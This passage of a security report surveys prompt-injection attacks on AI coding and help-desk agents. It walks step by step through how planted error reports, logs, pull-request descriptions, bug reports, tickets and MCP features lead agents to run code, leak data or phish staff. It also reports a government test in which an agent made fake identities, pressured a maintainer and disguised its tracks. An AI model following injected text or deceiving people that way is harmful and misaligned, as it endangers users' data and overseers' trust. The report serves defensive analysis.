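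Over 100 agents acted on the planted reports. Tenet Security describe this as controlled testing, but they also report confirmed execution of their code at outside organisations, ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. This figure pools several products, so it does not show whether some resisted better than others. The agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data.

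Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Sentry has a reasonable case, because it exists to collect reports from strangers' browsers and has no dependable way to tell a real crash from an invented one. It could still make its own layout harder for a report to imitate, although the report would still contain the instruction.

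If the host requires approval before it runs a command, the developer can refuse, and a sandbox (a closed environment with restricted access to files and the network) would limit what the command could reach. Tenet's claim that no security control catches the attack is therefore too strong. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, and it concludes in its report that only monitoring the agent as it runs can help.

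In August 2026 Tenet extended the method to other kinds of log, under the name "Ghostjacking". One target was Cloudflare, which routes about a fifth of web traffic and blocks requests that look malicious. SC Media reports that the attacker only had to get a request blocked to put text into Cloudflare's log. An agent that reads the log then reads the attacker's text in the record of the blocked request. Another target was the monitoring service Datadog, for which the researchers found more than 2,700 exposed keys that let outsiders add log entries. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, read a planted entry there and ran a malicious package.

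The reach of Ghostjacking is less clear than the headlines suggest. In *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Coker (2026) cites Tenet as saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that nearly half use Cloudflare and about the same share use Datadog, but a company can use either product without letting an agent act on its logs. SC Media reports that six Fortune 500 companies have a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up.

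SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying that in the new Sentry attack, one compromised AI became an insider that "vouched for the attacker to the next". Jira is a natural place for this to happen. When an agent reads a hostile error report and files a ticket about it, the attacker's claims appear under an employee's name and look like a colleague's conclusion to the next agent that reads the ticket.

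### Hidden text in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's system for storing code and tracking work on it. Developers use it to submit pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description for the reviewer. On 21 July 2026, the company Manifold Security published an attack that hides instructions in that description.

*Invisible Ink* (2026), on the website of the security company Secure.com, explains that the hidden text does not appear in the reviewer's browser. A developer's AI assistant does receive it, and in Manifold's demonstration the assistant leaked data from projects that should have been out of reach. It could do this because it works with the developer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) notes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. The cloud security company Aviatrix attributes the flaw to Microsoft's MCP server, which handled pull request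 descriptions without guardrails against prompt injection.

This attacker is less of an outsider than the others. Anyone can email a help desk, but only people with some access to a private project can open a pull request in it. The attack suits a contractor, or someone who has stolen a contractor's password, who can see one project and wants data from other projects.

In the earlier cases, a careful engineer who read the Jira ticket before handing it to an agent might have noticed a strange request or a block of encoded text. Reading the Azure DevOps description in a browser would not help, because the browser does not show the hidden text that the agent receives.

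Attackers can also reach Azure DevOps by routes other than pull requests. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra, warns that somebody could hide a command in a bug report or work item, such as an order to delete a repository. It notes that administrators can limit the agent to certain areas, such as work items but not code. This limit would not stop an attack that moves between projects within an area the agent is allowed to use.

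### Bug reports that ask for a harmful repair

A bug report can also do damage without any hidden or disguised instruction, because automated program repair systems are built to carry out the request in a report. They try to reproduce the fault, write a patch and test it. If the patch passes the tests, some systems submit it as a pull request.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote 51 hostile reports, some by hand and some with automated tools, and gave them to SWE-agent, a leading repair system. They used five tactics. Two only waste time. One produces an irrelevant change, such as a new file with the digits of pi spelled out in English, and the other describes realistic bugs whose repair achieves nothing. The remaining three cause security problems. One tries to get harmful test code into the patch, so that it runs on the project's testing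 machines and leaks their secrets. Another gets the system to add vulnerable code, and the last gets it to undo an earlier security fix.

Their main example concerns Django, a widely used kit for building websites, whose developers had fixed a published security flaw. The hostile report complained that the fix was breaking legitimate pages and asked for its removal. It then passed through the following checks:

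1. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens text for unsafe content, classified the report as harmless.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, which checked whether the report was suitable for automatic repair, accepted it.
3. SWE-agent wrote a patch that removed the security fix.
4. GitHub Copilot reviewed the patch, and the code scanner CodeQL analysed it. Neither flagged the returning flaw.

Of the 51 reports, 90% led to a patch that served the attacker's aim. The best filter before repair blocked 47% of the reports. Checks on the finished patch worked in 58% of cases, but they often needed a person. The 90% figure includes reports meant only to waste time, so it doesn't measure how many left a security hole. It also comes from a single repair system. A patch can harm people only once it is in the real program, and a human reviewer may stop it before then if they have time and know why the original fix was needed.

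The filters' low score is unsurprising. The Django report contains a false claim about a bug and a proposed change that follows from it, with no order to ignore previous instructions and no request for secrets. Security fixes sometimes break legitimate pages, and an honest complaint would read much the same. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found a similar weakness in how agents handle results from hostile servers, with agents accepting false data far more readily than requests for secrets.

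Hostile reports also cost little to produce, while defenders have to pay for every attempted repair and for the reviewer's time. To make their reports convincing, Przymus and colleagues built a tool that collects the relevant code and past changes from a project and passes them to Devstral, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. Because the attacker runs the model, no AI company can refuse the request or close the account. Requiring people to log in before they file a report would add little protection, because attackers can create or buy fake identities.

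Przymus and colleagues introduce their work by saying that adversaries have already used crafted Jira tickets in real-world attacks on Atlassian's MCP infrastructure. They appear to mean Cato's attack, which researchers carried out as a demonstration.

### How the cases differ

| Case | Who can write the text | What triggers the agent | Whose rights it uses | Whether a person approved | What the test showed |
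|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira support ticket (Waizel and colleagues) | Any customer | An engineer asks for help with the ticket | The engineer's | Not reported for individual calls | Internal data appeared in the attacker's ticket |
| Jira and Cursor, repository (Zenity Labs) | Anyone who emails support | A developer asks for help with the ticket | The developer's | No, auto-run was on | The agent sent out an access token |
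| Jira and Cursor, local files (Zenity Labs) | Anyone who emails support | A developer asks for help with the ticket | The developer's | No, the transfer was waiting for approval | The agent found dummy credentials and prepared to send them |
| Sentry error report (Tenet Security) | Anyone who copies a public key | A developer asks for errors to be fixed | The developer's | Only the original request | Test code ran at outside organisations |
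| Azure DevOps pull request (*Invisible Ink*) | Anyone who can open a pull request | A developer's assistant reads the description | The developer's | Not reported | Data leaked from other projects |
| Program repair (Przymus and colleagues) | Anyone who can file a bug report | The report passes automatic filters | The repair system's | Not before the patch, possibly after | 90% of 51 reports produced the patch the attacker wanted |

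Zenity's and Tenet's attacks enter through one server and do their harm through another tool, such as the file reader, the web browser or the command line. A host could block these attacks by preventing text from Jira or Sentry from influencing those tools. This would not stop Cato's or Manifold's attacks, where a single server supplies both the hostile text and the private data. Stopping them requires a boundary inside the server, between one customer's ticket and the rest of the help desk, or between one project and the next.

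Neither boundary would stop the Django report, because the repair system used only the tools it needed, on the project it was supposed to change. It went wrong by treating the bug reporter's claims as true.

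## False tickets that ask staff for credentials

The bug ticket that the agent created from the attacker's manual page is now in Jira under the engineer's name. In the earlier attacks, the agent did the harm with its tools, but a false ticket relies on a person to complete the attack. The support worker who picks it up finds instructions to sign in urgently at a linked page, which the attacker runs, or to post a password or access key in a comment.

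An attacker who can already make the agent act still has reason to steal a staff member's password. The agent can use only the tools the company has connected to it, and only while somebody is running it. A support worker's password may also open the email system, the billing system and the administration pages, and it keeps working until somebody changes it. An attacker with permission to create a ticket can use a false one to obtain that password and take control of the person's whole account.

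### What makes the ticket believable

| Feature | Where it comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sender | The engineer's sign-in, which the agent uses | A reader who checks the name finds a real colleague |
| Real project | The agent, which can see the company's projects | The ticket sits in the team's normal queue, among genuine bugs |
| Technical detail | The attacker's page and the engineer's conversation with the agent | The library and version are ones the company really uses |
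| Deadline | The attacker's page | The reader has less time to check, and a reason to skip the usual procedure |
| Assignment | The agent, if its tool can set an assignee | One person is responsible and cannot leave the ticket to somebody else |

Someone who writes a targeted phishing email has to find out who works at the company, what they work on and which software they use. In this attack, the agent gathers most of this information. The operator of the documentation server doesn't need to know the name of any project in the company's Jira, because the model can look one up.

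This gives the attacker less control, because the model writes the ticket from the attacker's text and may shorten it, soften it or leave out the link. The model may also refuse. In Zenity's tests, Cursor turned down a ticket that asked outright for access keys, and a model might also refuse to ask a colleague for a password. Nobody has published a measurement of how often models refuse to write such a ticket.

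Companies rely heavily on email filters to catch phishing. The filters check whether the sending server is authorized to use the sender's address, and many also check where the links lead. The agent creates the false ticket directly in Jira with a tool call, so there is no phishing email to filter. Jira often emails the assignee about a new ticket, but that notification comes from Atlassian's mail system, so it passes every check on the sender. A filter might still catch the phishing link if the notification includes it and somebody has already reported it.

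A false login page sends the secret directly to the attacker. If the ticket instead asks staff to put the secret in a comment on an internal ticket, an outsider cannot read it and would need an agent to read the comment later and send it out through another tool. An attacker who is a customer can read public replies on their own ticket, but that ticket plainly comes from a customer, so it lacks the advantage of an internal sender. The login page is therefore more practical for an outsider, while the comment suits an attacker who already has a Jira account.

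### What researchers have shown so far

As of early December 2026, there is no known published incident in which an injected agent filed a false ticket and a worker gave up credentials because of it. No researcher is known to have demonstrated the whole chain either, though there is better evidence for the individual steps.

The closest published description is a second scenario from Cato Networks, whose researchers demonstrated the theft of internal data through a support ticket. Waizel and colleagues imagine a company that takes feature requests from a partner firm through Jira Service Management:

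1. The attacker takes over the email account of somebody at the partner firm and submits a request that contains instructions for an AI model.
2. Some time later, a product manager answers the request with an automatic AI reply. The agent reads the instructions and adds a comment to every open issue in the company's Jira. The comment announces a change to an internal Confluence page and links to a fake copy of one.
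3. The next day, a tester finds the comment on one of their own issues and opens the link. The page looks like an internal research document with nothing useful in it, so the tester closes it and goes back to work.
4. In the background, the page has connected the tester's computer to the attacker's server. Malware arrives, extracts the tester's credentials and lets the attacker move on to other machines.

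Cato did not carry out this scenario. The first two steps are plausible because they need the same access the researchers demonstrated, but with a different Jira tool. The fourth step is the weakest. An up-to-date browser does not normally install a program when someone opens a page, so the attacker would also need an unpatched flaw or a tester willing to run a file. A false login page would require neither. The tester never enters a password in Cato's version, so it is better evidence that attackers could deliver false tickets than that they could use them to ask for credentials. A comment on every open issue would also be conspicuous, and one employee could expose the attack by asking the product manager about it.

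PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2024) shows how an attacker can make an AI assistant ask staff for credentials, though in Slack rather than Jira. The attacker posts a message with instructions in a public channel. A colleague then asks the assistant to find an access key they keep in a private channel. The assistant reads the attacker's message along with the key, and answers with a fake error and a link to sign in again. The link contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker. In a second version, the assistant shows the colleague an ordinary phishing link instead.

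PromptArmor points out that the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results, so the victim was unlikely to notice where the link came from. Slack later patched the problem, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The demonstration shows that injected text can make a trusted work tool display a login request. Unlike a false ticket, the link appeared only to the person who had asked the AI a question, and that person knew an AI was answering. Someone reading a Jira ticket may not know that an agent was involved.

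### Fake identities in a government test

An agent can also deceive people without injected instructions. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran it with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included at least one unsanctioned action. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not separate incidents.

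That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which required a human maintainer's approval. It researched the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

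The agent also sent files and messages directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. In other places the agent was itself the outsider attempting prompt injection, planting hidden instructions for AI systems to find.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and lists several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the models differed from the versions available to the public. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in some runs without that error. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and it is unclear how far they understood that the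 people were real. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". AISI does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about what the incident implies for agents with ordinary jobs. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and sees the greater danger in people who equip agents to do harm. If Mitchell is right, a help-desk agent with no hacking task is less worrying. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. On that view, an agent that needed a password to finish a support task might ask a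 colleague for it under false pretences. AISI's runs cannot show which view is right, because all of them were hacking tasks.

A host can prevent an attacker from steering an agent by keeping the attacker's text out of the agent's context or limiting its influence. That defence doesn't work when an agent deceives people in pursuit of its own task, because there are no injected instructions to filter. In both cases, it would help to limit whom the agent may write to and to ensure that people who receive its messages are free to refuse. AISI notes that in several cases there was no technical barrier, and only human vigilance could stop the agent from succeeding.

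### How often people comply

No published study has measured how often staff hand over credentials because of a false ticket. The nearest evidence comes from phishing emails.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month experiment that sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. The researchers randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Employees who received training after falling for an email failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received no training. Employees who had recently taken the organisation's mandatory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

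The subject of the email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. These click rates overstate the share who would give up a password, because some people who click will stop when they see a login form.

The low figure for the Outlook email suggests that many people have learned to distrust messages about their passwords. A false ticket that openly asks for a password may therefore fool few people, even if it comes from a colleague's account. The holiday email is the more worrying comparison, because people have less reason to question a link that seems to be part of normal work, and support staff open links in tickets all day.

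AI-written messages can be as persuasive as those by human specialists. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. Without human help, an AI system researched the members of one group online and wrote each a personal email, and 54% clicked on the link. Emails by human experts also reached 54%, and generic phishing emails reached 12%. The groups were small, and again the researchers measured clicks. But the result supports the idea that personal detail accounts for much of a phishing email's success, and an agent inside a company's Jira has better detail than a system that searches the web.

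Training shown to people who have just clicked on a phishing email can also make them more likely to fall for later ones, according to *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), which followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The company's button for reporting suspicious emails worked better. Enough staff used it, quickly enough, to reveal new phishing campaigns soon after they began. A similar button on Jira tickets would let the first suspicious reader warn the others, although it would help less with a ticket that only one person opens.

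In 2023, Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, was attacked through a help desk run by the IT company Cognizant, according to a lawsuit Clorox filed in July 2025. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the desk, posed as an employee who could not log in, and asked for new credentials, and that staff reset the password and the second login factor without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and describes its role as narrow help-desk work.

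No AI agent took part, and the attacker wanted a reset, whereas a false ticket asks for the worker's own password. But both exploit service staff's habit of resolving requests quickly. Staff deal all day with people who are locked out and in a hurry, and the job rewards them for speed.

### Servers that ask the user directly

An MCP server can also ask the user a question without writing to Jira. While handling a tool call, the server can ask the host to show the user a request for more information, which the protocol calls elicitation. The feature has good uses. For example, in Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July 2026 revision, the database company Supabase says it wants its tools to check with the user before they run a query that would delete data.

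The June 2025 version of the specification (Glama keeps a copy) barred servers from requesting sensitive information through elicitation. But some servers need a secret, such as a key for an outside service, so the November 2025 revision added a separate route for these cases.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the current rules for both routes. In form mode, the host shows the user a form and passes the answers back to the server. Servers must not use a form to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, though they may ask for a name or an email address. For secrets they must use URL mode, in which the server supplies a web address and the user opens it in a browser and types the secret there. Neither the host nor the model sees it.

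The host must also make clear which server sent the request and let the user decline. In URL mode, it must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. It should highlight the domain and warn about addresses with deceptive characters.

If the server follows these rules, passwords stay out of the model's context, where a later injection could extract them. But a hostile server can break the rules, and the host can't reliably detect this. A form can contain only simple fields, such as text, numbers and choices from a list, and the special text formats cover email addresses, web addresses and dates. There is no "password" type that a host could block, so the host would have to interpret the form's wording to catch a forbidden request.

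A hostile server can also use URL mode as intended and send the user to a false login page on its own domain. The host will then display the server's name and the page's real address, but the user has to notice that neither belongs to the company the page imitates. The reader of a false ticket gets less information than this, because the elicitation rules do not apply to text that a server returns as a result and an agent copies into Jira. The ticket shows the engineer's name and does not mention the documentation server.

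The specification also describes a phishing attack in which the server and the login page are both genuine. Alice, the attacker, asks the server to connect her to an outside service, and the server gives her a sign-in link. She sends the link to Bob, who uses the same server. Bob signs in to the real service, believing he is connecting his own account, and the server stores his access under Alice's name. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the link is the one who made the request. If a server skips that check, a Jira ticket would be a convenient way for Alice to send Bob the link.

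### The phantom task

The security researcher Elliot Belt found a way to make an honest server deliver an attacker's request for credentials. Belt, in *MCP Phantom Task Injection*, combined elicitation with two other features of the November 2025 specification. One was the session ID, a string that the server gave each connected host so that it could match later requests to the right connection. The other was tasks, an experimental feature for work too slow to finish within one tool call. The attack runs as follows:

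1. The attacker gets hold of the victim's session ID, for example from the logs of a proxy that records the headers of web requests.
2. With a single request that carries the stolen ID, the attacker starts a task on the server. The task needs a login to an outside service.
3. The server pauses the task and asks for the login. It sends the question to the owner of the session, who is the victim.
4. The victim sees a request from a server they chose and trust, and fills it in.
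5. The attacker uses the same session ID to collect the result of the task, which contains the credentials.

The usual signs of phishing are missing because the sender and the connection are both genuine. Belt demonstrated the chain on a server he wrote himself, using a setting that approved every request in place of a human victim. The demonstration shows that the messages travel as described, but it didn't test how many people would type in a password.

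The attack also needs a server that requires no login of its own and breaks several rules in the protocol's specification. Belt considers the lack of a login common for tools that developers run locally. Belt reported the finding to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative" because a server that followed the specification would block the attack. Anthropic still passed the finding on to the protocol's maintainers and agreed that the specification should state the requirements more clearly. Belt calls Anthropic's position fair but points out that the rules were scattered across the specification, so a developer could easily miss how they fit together.

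The July 2026 revision removed the parts of the protocol that this attack depends on. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions or a session ID, and a server can no longer start a conversation with the user's host. The server must ask for any information it needs in its reply to a request, and the host then resends the request with the answer attached. An attacker who starts a tool call that needs a password is now the one asked for it. The maintainers also moved tasks into an optional extension and dropped the method that Belt used to collect the result.

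In the new extension, a host that starts a long task receives a task ID, which it uses to ask about the task's progress. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that the extension's text doesn't require a server to check who is asking. Anyone who has a task ID may be able to read the result, answer the server's questions in the user's place or cancel the task. The design proposal included this requirement as one of four security points, and the published text repeats the other three word for word. Mindgard thinks the fourth was dropped by accident and reported the omission to the maintainers on 30 July.

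Developers can still add the check, and Mindgard urges them to. But Model Context Protocol acknowledges in its proposal that many servers have no user identity to tie a task to, which leaves the task ID as "the only line of defense". Task IDs can leak much as session IDs did. Model Context Protocol's draft of the extension, *Tasks*, requires hosts to put the ID in a header of each request about the task, where a proxy may log it. Mindgard adds that such identifiers also end up in support tickets.

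The remaining weakness differs from Belt's, in which a stolen session ID let the attacker put a question in front of the victim. An attacker who steals a task ID can instead read or interfere with work that the victim started, which could expose a secret only if the server included one in the task. Secrets that a user enters in URL mode are safer because they go directly to the server's web page.

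The older attack may still work against a server that runs the November 2025 version with tasks enabled and no login. Both sides of a connection have to use the new revision, and programs built with the TypeScript software kit do not use it unless the developer turns it on, according to the kit's beta guide, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

### Defences for the person who reads the ticket

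**Passkeys** are the strongest protection against a false login page. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that stays on the user's device or in their password manager. The browser uses the key only on the website the user created it for, so the passkey does not work on a copy at another address, even if the copy is convincing and the user is in a hurry. Support workers don't have to recognize the false page, which matters a great deal if training achieves as little as Ho and colleagues found.

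A passkey protects one login at one site, so it doesn't protect the database passwords and access keys that technical staff also handle. If the company still accepts a password as a fallback, the false page can collect that instead. Malware on the worker's computer, as in Cato's scenario, can steal a session after the worker has signed in. In the attack with Alice and Bob, Bob signs in to the genuine service, so the passkey works normally and Alice still gets access.

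A rule against putting secrets in tickets is easy to introduce and gives workers a clear reason to refuse such requests. The company also needs another way to share credentials, such as a shared password manager, or someone will make an exception during the first real outage. The rule covers tickets that ask staff to post credentials in a comment, but not tickets that link to an outside sign-in page, because a worker who signs in there has put nothing in the ticket.

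**Secret scanning** software backs up the rule by searching tickets and comments for credentials. It works best on access keys, many of which have a recognisable prefix or length. Ordinary passwords have no fixed form, so the scanner either misses them or raises constant false alarms. If the scanner runs after Jira saves a comment, Jira may already have emailed the secret to everyone following the ticket, and the company then has to replace the credential as well as delete the comment. The scanner can't detect credentials that a worker types into the attacker's website.

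Jira could also visibly label tickets written by agents. The false ticket depends on the reader believing that a colleague wrote it, and a label would weaken that belief. The host or Atlassian's server would have to add the label, because an attacker could instruct the model to leave it out. The label would identify the kind of program that wrote the ticket but not the source of its claims, so an attacker's text would get the same label as a legitimate summary. Readers would also learn to ignore the label as more teams let agents file their routine tickets. A label that named the source, such as "based on a page from an outside documentation server", would be more useful, but the host would have to track that source.

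Finally, the worker can **confirm the request through a second channel** by calling the engineer whose name is on the ticket. The worker has to take the number from the staff directory, since an attacker can put a false one in the ticket. The call takes a few minutes and works against any kind of lure, but the worker has to ask whether the engineer really needs them to sign in at that address, and why. If the worker asks only whether the engineer filed the ticket, the engineer may well say yes, because they may remember approving a bug report that the agent proposed, without having read the part that asks for a login.

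Support from other accounts on the same ticket can't replace the call. The agent in AISI's test created several identities to press one maintainer, and an agent with access to Jira could add a comment in the engineer's name to back up its own ticket. The call fails if the engineer has read the same page as the agent and believes the false report. Somebody then has to check the fault with the library's developers, using contact details that did not come from the documentation server.

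## How the agent reads databases and company records and sends them out

An attacker does not need a password to steal a company's data if the agent can already read it. The attacker only has to get the agent to copy the private records somewhere the attacker can see them, which security engineers call exfiltration. In Cato's demonstration, the agent put the data in a comment on the attacker's own ticket. Attacks on databases and on Atlassian's AI assistant have used that route and several others.

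### A support ticket that empties a database

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack through the MCP server of Supabase, which provides databases to software developers. In the demonstration, a developer used Cursor to work on an app that had a support desk.

The database used row-level security, which limits which rows of a table each account may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists the three accounts involved. A customer using the public support form could only create their own ticket and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected through an account called "service_role", which skips row-level security by design.

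1. The attacker submits a support ticket with instructions for an AI model in the message. The database stores it as ordinary text.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor fetches them through Supabase's server, and the message enters the model's context.
3. The agent follows the instructions and queries a table of private data.
4. It writes the private rows into the attacker's ticket, in a field that the attacker can see.

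The agent was a confused deputy, because it used service_role, which is allowed to run all of these queries. A support worker deceived by the same ticket could not have leaked much, because the worker's account cannot open the private tables.

Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A host that kept its servers strictly apart would not have stopped this attack or Cato's.

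Supabase responded in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without extra safeguards risks a leak, but says that no customer has reported one through MCP. It also denies that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, while acknowledging that the server ran "at a higher privilege" in this case. That is accurate but not very reassuring, because the account the agent was using was exempt from the row-level security rules.

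Supabase's engineers wrapped query results in a warning that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warning on weaker models that are easier to fool. They also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without removing it, and Supabase concludes that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (the live records of real users), and to give it a test database or anonymised data instead. This is a strong defence for someone building an app, because an agent cannot leak records it can't reach. But Supabase notes that many people who program with AI have no test database and develop directly on the live one. The advice suits a help desk even less, because support staff need a real customer's records to find out why that customer's exports fail.

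Read-only access would have blocked step 4, but the agent could still have read the private rows, and another tool might have sent them out. This could happen at the company with three connections, where the database server runs only read-only queries but the agent can post what it reads through Atlassian's server.

### A correct query about the wrong person

In the Supabase attack, a filter or a careful engineer could have noticed the commands in a ticket and the query that followed, on a table nobody had asked about. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows neither of these signs.

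In the agents the study examined, the model writes a single program that calls all the tools it needs, rather than calling them one at a time and reading each result. Only the final result enters the model's context, so it may never see the values that pass from one tool to the next. Anthropic and Cloudflare have both introduced versions of this approach, which saves time and greatly reduces the amount of text the model has to process.

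The researchers built a database server that records which passkeys open which doors, and made one of its tools hostile. A user then asked which doors Emma could open:

1. The agent's program called a tool that is supposed to return a person's passkey, and gave it Emma's name.
2. The tool returned John's passkey.
3. The program put that passkey into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and asked for every door it opens.
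4. The database ran the query and returned genuine records. The agent had John's doors and took them for Emma's.

Someone reviewing the program would find the right tables and condition, but would need to know Emma's real passkey to notice that this one is wrong.

Another of the paper's attacks is easier to see because the tampering shows in the query itself. The researchers put an instruction in the description of a file that the agent reads while looking for tools. When a user asked who had access to a certain door, the agent wrote a query for everyone who did not have access.

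A third attack changed the database. A tool returned a fake error message containing an instruction. The agent rewrites its program whenever something fails, and it wrote the instruction into the new version. The agent then created an administrator account with access to every door before answering the user's question. An attacker who could use such an account would have that access without needing the agent.

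Felendler and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, and report that success rates were consistent between them, without giving the rates. They also list the false passkey as a threat only to agents that write programs. This is doubtful, because a model that sees the passkey before using it still cannot tell that it is John's. In the YouTube attack by Li and colleagues, a hostile helper changed a search phrase in much the same way, and no program was involved.

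The paper treats the false passkey as an attack on integrity, in which the user gets wrong information. The same kind of attack becomes a leak if the answer goes to someone who has no right to it. Suppose the help desk adds an outside service that converts customers' names into account numbers. An attacker who controls the service and is also a customer asks for their own latest invoice. The service returns another customer's number, and the agent fetches that customer's invoice and includes it in the reply to the attacker. The engineer who approves the reply sees the agent doing what the customer asked. Nobody has published a test of this version, but it requires little more than a false number and a shared account that can read every customer's record.

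To defend against these attacks, the researchers run the program in a sandbox, check its code beforehand, and have a separate model compare the result with the user's request. They report that these layers blocked all their attacks in every trial, though they did not test them against an attacker who knew about the defences. The sandbox and the code check can do little about a false passkey, since the program is correct and stays within its permissions. The separate model probably could not recognise a list of door codes as John's. A more reliable solution is to have the database find Emma's passkey in its own tables, as part of the same query, so that the outside tool cannot substitute another.

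### Hidden text in a file given to Rovo

A company can have the same problem without installing any MCP server. Atlassian's own AI assistant, Rovo, works across Jira and Confluence and can also search connected products such as Slack and Google Workspace. It can read whatever its user can read. According to The Hacker News (2026), it is on by default for apps on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans.

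On 5 August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how a document could make Rovo send a user's company data to an attacker. In the demonstration, the user uploads what appears to be a guide to managing a backlog of work and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. Hidden text in the document then makes it add what it has found to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker and open that address. The attacker reads the tickets and Confluence pages in their web server's log. A user who returns to the chat later finds sensible suggestions for their tickets and no trace of the theft.

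Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. Fetching a web page can send out stolen data in the address, as it did in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins, but a designer may think of it as reading and therefore safer than posting a comment or editing a ticket.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned content and ask it to do something. The objection is fair, although people do both with an assistant every day. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file, but says the hidden text could also be in a support ticket or a connected product. A ticket would let anyone who can email the help desk use the attack.

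The attack also worked after PromptArmor switched off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left the separate tool for opening the results, and the attack needs only that second tool. An administrator who turned off web search to keep Rovo off the internet could reasonably have thought the setting had worked. So far, the only evidence for this finding is PromptArmor's own tests.

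PromptArmor attributes the leak to Rovo's failure to check URLs that it constructs itself. Rovo could refuse to open a URL unless the complete URL appeared in the user's request or in a search result. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack. An attacker could still supply a list of complete URLs and learn something from which ones Rovo opened, but the data would leak far more slowly.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, then published, saying it had heard nothing more. On 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and none is publicly known as of early December 2026. Atlassian may have fixed the problem without announcing it, since it can change Rovo on its own servers.

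Atlassian's only known public response is a statement in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an article about a different Rovo attack. A spokesperson says that an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content containing a prompt injection, and that such attacks affect AI systems across the industry. The spokesperson compares them to phishing and recommends that customers check that content "comes from a trusted source". Atlassian also says it is working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions, but it names no fix for the attack route PromptArmor found.

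The comparison with phishing puts too much responsibility on the user. Someone who receives a phishing email can read it, whereas the text in PromptArmor's document was hidden. Cursor advised developers to accept only trusted content, which is as impractical for a help desk as it was for them.

An administrator can block Rovo for particular apps, and the newer access settings on the Enterprise plan also allow control by user group. But on a site with several Jira products, blocking Rovo in one leaves its search and chat available if another still has Rovo enabled.

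### A link that typed the user's question

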